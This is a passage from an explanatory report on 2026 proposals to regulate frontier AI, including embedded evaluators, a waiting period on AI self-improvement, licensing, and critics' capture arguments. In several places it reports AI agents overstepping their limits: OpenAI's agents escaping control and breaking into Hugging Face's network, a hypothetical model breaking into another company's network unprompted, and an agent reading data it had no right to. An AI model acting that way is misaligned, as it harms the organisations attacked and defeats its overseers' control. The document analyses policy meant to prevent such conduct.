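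Amodei's other reason for going further was that AI had, he wrote, been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. Suleyman had wanted governments to license this kind of self-improvement in 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code is not the same as faster progress, but other evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by the end of November, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

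Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own coherently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two, he argued, they could greatly reduce the risk.

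### Evaluators inside the company

The September essay set out three steps. Each frontier developer would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The second step needs government support, because some kinds of coordination between rivals are legally difficult. (Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.)

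Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for a law or for its rivals. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods and finished models are safe. He considers this the key to verifying any agreement on pace. For example, two developers that each promise not to start a training run before March can't see inside each other's data centers, but an evaluator at each company could check that the promise is kept.

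The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The largest American banks have had resident examiners for decades. The examiners can ask for almost any record and see problems that a bank would never put in a public report.

On-site examiners also miss things. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex bets on corporate debt. Thomas Curry, who then ran the agency that supervised the bank, told the Senate that it had about 65 examiners on site. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits in the months before, and the examiners had not followed up. Access alone is therefore not enough, because someone also has to notice the important fact among thousands of others and insist on an answer.

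Bank examiners also have legal powers that Anthropic's evaluators lack. An examiner works for the government, and a bank can't ask her to leave. Evaluators a company invites depend on its goodwill, much as Google's short-lived ethics board did. Amodei asked governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and such a law would fix much of this problem. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

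### The five principles of November

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the terms. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants much stricter rules.

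A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover whether the model might pursue goals its developer did not intend, how the developer would monitor it, and how well the developer could prevent theft. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would then test the model. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators and publicly disclose serious incidents.

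The government could block commercial releases, as in the June plan, but now it could also block training and internal use. This is the biggest change, and it would have applied to OpenAI's escaped agents. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes about judgment calls however good the process is, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

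The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei points out that self-improvement covers a broad range of activities. At one extreme, AI developers have for years used models to write code that filters data, which nobody finds alarming. At the other, a model might design its successor, which designs the next, without any human understanding the process. He thinks this may soon be possible and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

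The law would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. This partly solves the boundary problem in Suleyman's licensing idea. Officials would not have to sort every use of AI in research into permitted and forbidden kinds, since developers could use older models for all of it. They would still have to decide when a new model is "significantly" better, and which uses of it count as improving the next one.

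Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models starts a new one. It is not much longer because the developer continues its research during each wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

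Lifland similarly estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. This estimate and the previous one come from the same group's forecasting work, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide, though the agency could narrow the gap by lengthening the wait.

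The fifth principle is about the overall rate of progress. According to Lifland, Amodei favors "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the compute that developers may use for AI research. A cap is easier to measure, but it would slow both safe and dangerous research.

Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that developers who comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Regulators will miss some dangers, and if compliance protected developers from lawsuits, they would have little financial reason to look for dangers that the official tests did not cover.

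Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of this in weaker form. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, an experiment it may extend. Amodei himself proposed 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect their weights and improve their alignment. According to Constantin, it also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

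Amodei has a theory, which he calls the Race to the Top, about why voluntary steps help. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that demand little of a company. It is less likely to work for delays, which make a company fall behind its competitors, and Amodei does not rely on it. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

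Amodei still rejects a complete pause. He calls it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

### One model from training to release

Suppose Congress has passed Amodei's November outline, with the compute threshold and the four tests from June. Fenwick, the imaginary developer from earlier, wants to train a model called Heron that will exceed the threshold.

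Fenwick finishes its risk assessment on January 4. An embedded evaluator, who has a desk in the office and a staff login, compares the assessment with what the engineers are doing. Fenwick promised in the assessment to run monitoring software on every computer used in training, but she finds a group of machines without it. Fenwick installs the software, and training starts a week late. If Fenwick had refused, the agency could have begun proceedings to block the training run.

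Heron's training ends on April 12. The engineers would like it to start designing its successor, Ibis, the next morning, but under a 60-day wait they have to hold off until June 11. Until then, they keep using Heron's predecessor to design Ibis. Fenwick can use Heron to check its accounts after another risk assessment. Other uses are harder to classify, such as repairing a database that happens to contain the training data for Ibis. The law would have to specify who decides such cases, and there could be dozens a week.

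Meanwhile, licensed testers check Heron for the four dangers. It passes the tests for three of them. In the biology test, the testers get it to correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. Fenwick objects that the beginner could have found the same corrections in a textbook. The agency hears Fenwick's case but isn't convinced, so it blocks the release and publishes its reasons. Fenwick trains Heron to refuse such requests and adds a filter. The testers try for two weeks to get around both and fail. They report this to the agency, which lets Fenwick release Heron on July 20.

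In September, a customer's copy of Heron breaks into another company's network without being told to. Fenwick must disclose this publicly, and the agency can order it to withdraw the model.

The waiting period delayed Ibis but may not have delayed Heron's release, since the testing went on at the same time. The wait therefore costs a developer less than it sounds, because the company can still start earning money from its new model. The saving is smaller for a company that sees its new models mainly as research tools.

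### The bill that Politico published

On October 16, between Amodei's two autumn essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required model evaluators to have a license, and would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

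That is a much harder test to meet than "unacceptable risk". In Heron's case, the agency would have had to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, but it only had evidence that the model could help a beginner with a virus. Fenwick's lawyers would have asked who was planning an attack, and the agency would probably have had no answer. Courts protect companies from arbitrary officials, which was one of Amodei's concerns. But a standard this high would apply mostly to emergencies, when going to court may take too long.

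The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay calling for licensed testers, an administrative process for blocking models, and a federal law that would be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The essay is stricter than the draft on all three points. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the draft may reflect what the company thought Congress would pass, while the essay describes what it would like. A revised bill would help show which explanation is right.

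### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They give a reason that Amodei's essays do not stress. Altman and Brockman warn that even if AI systems perfectly pursue the goals their developers intend, which is the aim of most safety work, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote.

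The first of the memo's two principles calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Downes, who writes about education and technology, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a bit harsh on the second principle, which, like Altman's 2023 license but unlike Amodei's blocking power, puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it is a fair worry about the first, because a limit that "evolves" could rise every time a developer came near it.

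A limit also needs a unit of measurement, and Downes notes that the memo refers to perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, with p₁, p₂ and so on standing for the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely words. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Lower perplexity is better, and generally goes with better performance on other tasks.

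Perplexity is useful for comparing models with each other, since anyone can compute it on the same text, but it is awkward for comparing models with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people, though the models were far worse than people at most kinds of work. A limit on how smart AI becomes "relative to people" would therefore also need a way to translate a perplexity score into an advantage over people.

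The second principle relies on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI had just started to require them internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. If that is right, an honest auditor would reject every case beyond some threshold of capability, and the second principle would amount to a pause. A less strict auditor would have to approve cases on personal judgment.

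### Hassabis's self-regulator

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, examines their books, and can fine or expel them. FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

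An AI body like FINRA could hire experts at industry salaries and would not depend on Congress for its budget, an attractive feature given how little money the federal testing center has. It could also change its technical standards without new legislation. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none of them is essential to it. A frontier AI body might have only a handful of large members. Each would pay a considerable share of the body's budget and personally know the people deciding whether to approve its models. The body would also need a government agency behind it, as FINRA has the SEC, and AI has no such agency.

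FINRA's history suggests that uncertainty about jurisdiction can also keep a self-regulatory body from acting effectively. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before the authorities stopped him in 2009. FINRA's own review that year found that it had received warnings from several sources years earlier and failed to act effectively, partly because staff weren't sure it had jurisdiction over certificates issued by an offshore bank. An AI body would have similar doubts about a model that a member had trained abroad or was using only internally.

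FINRA mainly supervises firms and the people who work for them, and does not approve each investment before a broker sells it. Hassabis wants outside testing of models before release, so the new body would need a power for which FINRA sets little precedent.

On November 30, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact requiring that humans always control AI. That requirement sets a goal but does not specify a mechanism for achieving it. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments to "get this balance right".

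Microsoft has asked for legislation but has not proposed a comparable scheme. "There is no path forward without regulation," Suleyman said in an interview that VandeHei and Allen quote. The most concrete parts of Microsoft's position are the code of conduct and the call for disclosure described earlier.

### Where the plans agree and where they split

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had published by mid-July. All three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify that developers met them, and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Each wanted the United States to lead, pointed to near-term threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposed regulating only the most powerful models. That limit has not satisfied David Sacks,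 a White House adviser, who calls Amodei's later plan regulatory capture.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Get a license to develop AI above a set level of capability | A new federal agency and independent auditors | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing the license |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Have models above a compute threshold tested for four dangers; report incidents | A government agency, or private testers it authorizes | The government, if it finds an unacceptable risk |
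| Amodei, September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators; agree with other developers on standards and pace | The embedded evaluators | Developers acting together, with government support |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Undergo outside evaluation | Evaluators, who need no license | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Assess risks before training and internal use; wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government, which can also block training and internal use |
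| OpenAI, July and November 2026 | Stay within limits on capability relative to people; demonstrate safeguards before each threshold | Independent testers and a standards body | The standards body, by restricting access |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Have the most capable models tested before release | A body modeled on FINRA | That body, by restricting access |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Disclose capabilities to responsible third parties | Those third parties | Left to legislation |

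Developers agree on outside testing, but it is the easiest rule to agree on. They already let outsiders test some of their models, and a test places little burden on them unless someone can act on a bad result.

Amodei and Hassabis disagree about who should decide whether a model can be released. Amodei wants a federal agency that can stop a release itself. Under Hassabis's proposal, an industry-funded body would make the first decision, with the government supervising from a distance. In practice, whether a developer can ignore the testers may matter more than who employs them. A private body whose approval was legally required would be stronger than a federal agency that had to prove an imminent catastrophe in court.

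Amodei and OpenAI differ more fundamentally on pace. Amodei's waiting period limits speed, since each new generation of models would have to wait 60 or 90 days however capable models become, but after enough generations AI could reach any level of capability. OpenAI's first principle limits capability, at least until someone raises the limit, but would let a developer reach that limit as fast as it liked. A law could include both, but it would need an official count of days for the first, which exists, and an agreed measure of superhuman ability for the second, which does not yet exist.

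## The objection that such rules protect large developers and fix the wrong problems

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objects to most of the measures these plans share. He thinks audits, embedded evaluators and approval processes would protect the companies that propose them from competition. Other critics say that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules, that ordinary law already covers the harms seen so far, or that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves.

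Sacks is alleging regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules or the regulator to serve themselves. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Even without bribery, a rule can favor large companies if it costs every company about the same.

### Fixed costs

VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as calling the burdens in Amodei's November plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Suppose that audits, evaluators, security reviews and lawyers cost any developer $10 million a year. Fenwick, the imaginary frontier developer, would earn that much in a little over two hours if its annual revenue were $40 billion. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of that revenue.

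Sacks also says the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fenwick can spread the cost of one audit over millions of customers. But if the start-up adapts a model for each of its 40 customers, and each version needs a $500,000 assessment, the assessments use up its entire revenue. A carelessly drafted law could cause this by treating every adapted version of a big model as a new frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines mostly avoid the problem, because they treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

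Sacks's most specific complaint is about the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classed any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He repeated the objection after Amodei's November essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

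A rough calculation supports him. A good AI chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. On the same assumptions, a model trained with 10^27 operations would cost $1.4 billion. The $14 million cost will fall as computing gets cheaper.

Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports spare small companies. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes an August post in which Amodei says the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The Code, a newsletter, reproduces more of the post, including his claim that SB 53, the California law, completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. This slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller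 company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But on the assumptions above, training such a model would cost about $140 million, so few small companies will face these requirements.

An exemption like California's removes most of the fixed-cost problem. For a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $10 million cost would be 2 percent of revenue, a burden but unlikely to ruin it. Sacks is therefore right about a low compute threshold with no revenue test, but much less persuasive about a law with such a test. His concession about "true frontier companies" suggests that part of this dispute is about which companies the rules should cover.

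### Evidence from audits and data protection

The cost of company audits supports the fixed-cost argument. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tightened the rules on public companies' accounts. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies with stock worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

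Congress responded in 2010 by permanently exempting the smallest public companies from one of the most expensive requirements, an outside auditor's report on their internal controls. But Gao, Wu and Zimmerman had found in 2009 that companies just under the size cutoff invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay small. An AI start-up hoping to become enormous has less reason to stay small, though it might delay a training run that would cross a compute threshold.

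The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case. It governs how organizations collect and use personal data, and applies to a bakery's mailing list as well as to Google. Companies with fewer than 250 employees get some relief from record-keeping, but little other relief.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, on an index based on the vendors' relative market shares. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in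 advertising, the category that regulators scrutinized most. Peukert and colleagues, who followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google increased its market share while other vendors lost ground.

App developers may have been hit harder. Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the arrival of new apps by half. This estimate is less certain than the one about websites, because the law affected so much of the market at once that there was no good unaffected group for comparison. Some of the apps that left were probably of no value to anyone. But a fall in new apps is what we would expect if the capture argument is right, and customers wouldn't notice the absence of apps that were never built.

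These results cast doubt on the proposal of Battelle, who argued in 2023 that regulating what AI products may do would lead to capture, and that governments should instead regulate personal data to create "an even playing field". After Europe regulated personal data, the biggest companies became relatively stronger, at least in the short run.

For frontier AI, the GDPR is mainly evidence against rules that apply to every company, and weaker evidence against a law that covers only five or ten. But exempt companies could still lose customers. A website that was unsure whether a small vendor complied with the GDPR could choose Google as the safer option. Similarly, a hospital might prefer a model that government testers had examined to one from an exempt start-up, or demand that the start-up pay for the tests anyway. Letting exempt companies volunteer for cheap, simplified testing would help.

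### Cartels and conflicts of interest

Aviation, the precedent Suleyman liked, is also one of the clearest American examples of regulation protecting incumbents. Separately from the safety rules, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none. Congress began dismantling this system in 1978 but left the safety rules in place. New airlines soon appeared, and flying kept getting safer.

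This suggests that critics should worry most about powers to decide who may compete, and less about safety testing itself. A licensing agency could end up like the Civil Aeronautics Board if it could refuse newcomers for reasons unrelated to safety. An agreement among leading developers to limit their pace also needs scrutiny because it would work roughly like a cartel, with developers saving money on research while customers waited longer for better products.

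Sacks made this accusation in September, when Amodei and Altman called for pacing. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to stop pretending that governments must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they didn't want to build superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest course was to agree not to build it. But antitrust law makes such an agreement between competitors risky, although either company could slow down alone without violating that law.

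Amodei responds that pacing would hold back the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up. That would help challengers at first, but once they reached the frontier they would face the same limit and could not easily overtake the leaders. This might suit a leader with an established brand and millions of customers. That is a reason for a public body, rather than the companies, to set the pace, with a published justification and an expiry date.

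Open-source developers have a version of the capture argument that a revenue exemption does not fully answer. In 2023 Microsoft proposed requiring developers of advanced models to know who their customers are, as banks must. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) pointed out that open-source developers were unlikely to be able to comply, because anyone can download their models. Their obstacle was the way they distributed their work rather than the cost of compliance.

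Hassabis's proposed self-regulator could create the same difficulty. A body funded mainly by companies that sell access to closed models would naturally write standards that suit closed models, such as requirements to monitor customers or withdraw a model after an incident. An open-weight developer could not meet either requirement, however large its budget. Giving open-weight developers seats on the body would make such standards less likely to pass unnoticed, but it would not settle whether some of them are necessary.

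Critics also point to motive. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei deserves some skepticism because he has so much money at stake. He does, but so do his opponents who invest in start-ups for a living, such as Sacks and a16z, a venture capital firm that has published criticism of AI regulation. Rules requested for commercial reasons can still be good, as were the safety rules the airline industry asked for in 1926. A proposal's effect on competition depends on its thresholds, its costs and who controls entry, which outsiders can check without knowing its author's motives.

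### The attempt to control encryption

Steven Sinofsky, former head of Microsoft's Windows division, compares AI regulation with the US government's attempts to control encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. He made the comparison in "Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…", published in his newsletter, *Hardcore Software*, in September 2026. Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, summarizes his argument in *AI regulation* (2026) as a long series of attempts to control a core technology, followed by abuse of the controls. Neely adds that rules written before people agree on how a technology fails tend to lock in the wrong fix and are very hard to remove.

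For much of the 1990s, American companies could not freely export software with strong encryption, so Netscape shipped a version of its popular web browser with weaker encryption abroad. That version used 40-bit keys, of which there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars*, from Pessimists Archive, recounts how a French student broke the encryption in 1995. The student used about 120 computers to try keys for eight days. The American version had 128-bit keys, and trying those would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

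The government also wanted access to encrypted calls at home. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone conversations but let investigators with legal authority obtain a copy of the key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes the general scheme, called key escrow, in which a certified third party would hold a key to every device. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The project had ended by 1996.

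Blaze later wrote that a central database of keys would have been a target for foreign spies, and that escrow did not fit a computing world increasingly reliant on cheap, open-source security. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, as telling the Senate in 1996 that a bad government, once elected, could use such a system to watch everyone who opposed it. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, reports that the Clinton administration had relaxed export controls and stopped pushing for control at home by the turn of the millennium.

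Bad rules can be hard to remove, and in this case the weak export version outlived the policy. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

The comparison is weaker as a prediction that AI rules will fail. A competent programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips. Encryption mostly protects its users, so weakening it exposed them to criminals, but testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does not make it worse for law-abiding customers. The closest equivalent to Clipper would be a law requiring developers to build in a secret means of government control, and none of the main developer proposals includes such a requirement.

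Two of the lessons do carry over. Embedded evaluators and government testers would learn secrets from every leading developer, so they would be as attractive a target for spies as the key database would have been. And officials could abuse the power to block models, as Amodei recognizes.

It is harder to settle how long governments should wait before legislating. In *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (2026), a conversation that a16z published, Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that we will not truly understand the effects of advanced AI until we create it. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "targeting errors", rules that ban useful things while missing the real harm.

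Compute thresholds already look a bit like this, since California adopted one a year after o1-mini exposed their main weakness. But waiting for full understanding makes sense only if the mistakes along the way are small enough to recover from. Howard's argument has also lost some force since 2023, because developers have now created agents that break into other companies' computers, and legislators can write a rule about that failure without having to imagine it.

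### Whether existing law is enough

Neely says the harms seen so far, such as an agent reading material it had no right to read and a vendor keeping quiet about it, already fall under the law on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure. Chisholm (2026) makes the same case to legislators in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that courts should hold organizations responsible for fraud, discrimination or negligence whether a person or a machine was the source, so that nobody can escape liability by saying "the AI did it". This works well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank chose to use the system and the law on lending discrimination applies either way.

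Existing law is harder to apply to OpenAI's escaped agents. The main American law against hacking generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and it seems no one at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face. Negligence law fits better, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and there is little agreement on what that means when training such agents. Many courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. State laws requiring disclosure of data breaches mostly apply when personal information gets out, so an agent that stole only trade secrets might not trigger them.

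Courts could adapt, as they have to other technologies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a difficulty with asking whether an AI agent's conduct would have been illegal for a human. The more alien the agents' reasoning and actions become, the more often judges and juries would have to apply that test to things no human could do.

Sacks relies mainly on product liability, and Constantin reports that Sacks wants the companies to stop asking for an approval process that would replace it. Amodei's November plan would keep developers liable for negligence, which answers much of that complaint. The EU is going further: from December 9, 2026, its rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but will not have to prove negligence.

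Some critics on the left also want ordinary law to govern AI. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor known for opposing monopolies, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies' requests for antitrust immunity, a special regulator and federal rules that override state laws would all exempt AI from the law that binds everyone else. That is a good reason to reject the immunity and the override, but a special regulator need not replace existing law. Airlines, for example, have their own regulator, and passengers can still sue them.

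Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, whether its model does $30 million of damage or $30 billion. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Liability therefore does least to deter small companies from taking catastrophic risks, and those are the companies Sacks most wants to spare from audits.

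### Regulating uses

Howard's essay also argues for use-based regulation. In this view, a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. The ability that helps a bank write a clear fraud warning also helps a criminal write a convincing fraudulent email. No test of the model can separate these uses, but the law easily can because it already punishes fraud.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) likewise recommends that rules target use cases and impact, but it also gives a reason to be careful about relying on older rules. Policymakers designed many of them for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants. The paper finds that generative AI does not fit their assumptions about how developers train AI, what it produces and how many companies stand between the developer and the user.

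Regulating how AI is used is attractive when an identifiable person or organization makes the harmful decision and the harm can be put right. A rejected loan applicant can appeal, and a regulator can fine the bank. Neither remedy helps much after an epidemic, and a rule about how chatbots may be used will not deter someone willing to start one.

OpenAI's agents don't fit the pen analogy either, because nobody was directing them to attack anyone. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a law on uses could still have applied to it. But that law could have prevented the break-in only by requiring OpenAI to check, before setting the agents to work, whether they might escape and what they could then do. Such a check is a test of the model, which the use-based approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

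## The objection that the developers' proposals are too weak and their support unreliable

Many consumer groups and AI safety organizations think AI developers are asking for too little regulation, whereas Sacks thinks they are asking for too much. These groups also doubt that the companies will still support regulation when a bill that would really restrict them comes to a vote.

Twenty organizations took the first complaint to the leaders of the US Senate in a letter on September 16, 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the letter (ARI, 2026) and signed it alongside groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

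The signatories want any federal law to meet three minimum requirements. The government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. Independent evaluators should examine models and how companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree. Congress should let states pass stricter laws rather than replace strong state rules with weaker federal ones.

Their main reason is that outsiders have to rely too much on what the companies tell them. They write that developers have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own commitments. OpenAI's late and incomplete disclosure of its agents' escape supports their argument.

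Under California's SB 53, AI developers write their own safety standards and can weaken them, which they could not do if the government wrote the standards. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, a developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking the commitments in it. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that helps beginners grow a dangerous virus, and its new model does so. The developer can weaken the promise, explain why, and release the model without breaking its commitment.

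Amodei's November plan, published ten weeks after the letter, meets most of these demands. It would make testing compulsory, require the government to license any private testers, and mostly let states go further. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was much further from what the signatories wanted. So the objection that developers' proposals don't go far enough is strong against the draft bill and voluntary schemes, but fairly weak against the November plan. It is still doubtful whether Anthropic, or anyone else, will fight for that plan.

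### Wheeler's argument against self-regulation

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and earlier ran the cable and wireless industries' trade associations, so he has seen self-regulation both as a regulator and as an industry representative. In *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Wheeler (2023) noted that Altman was asking for a licensing agency while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was arranging an "AI Pact" of voluntary standards with the European Union.

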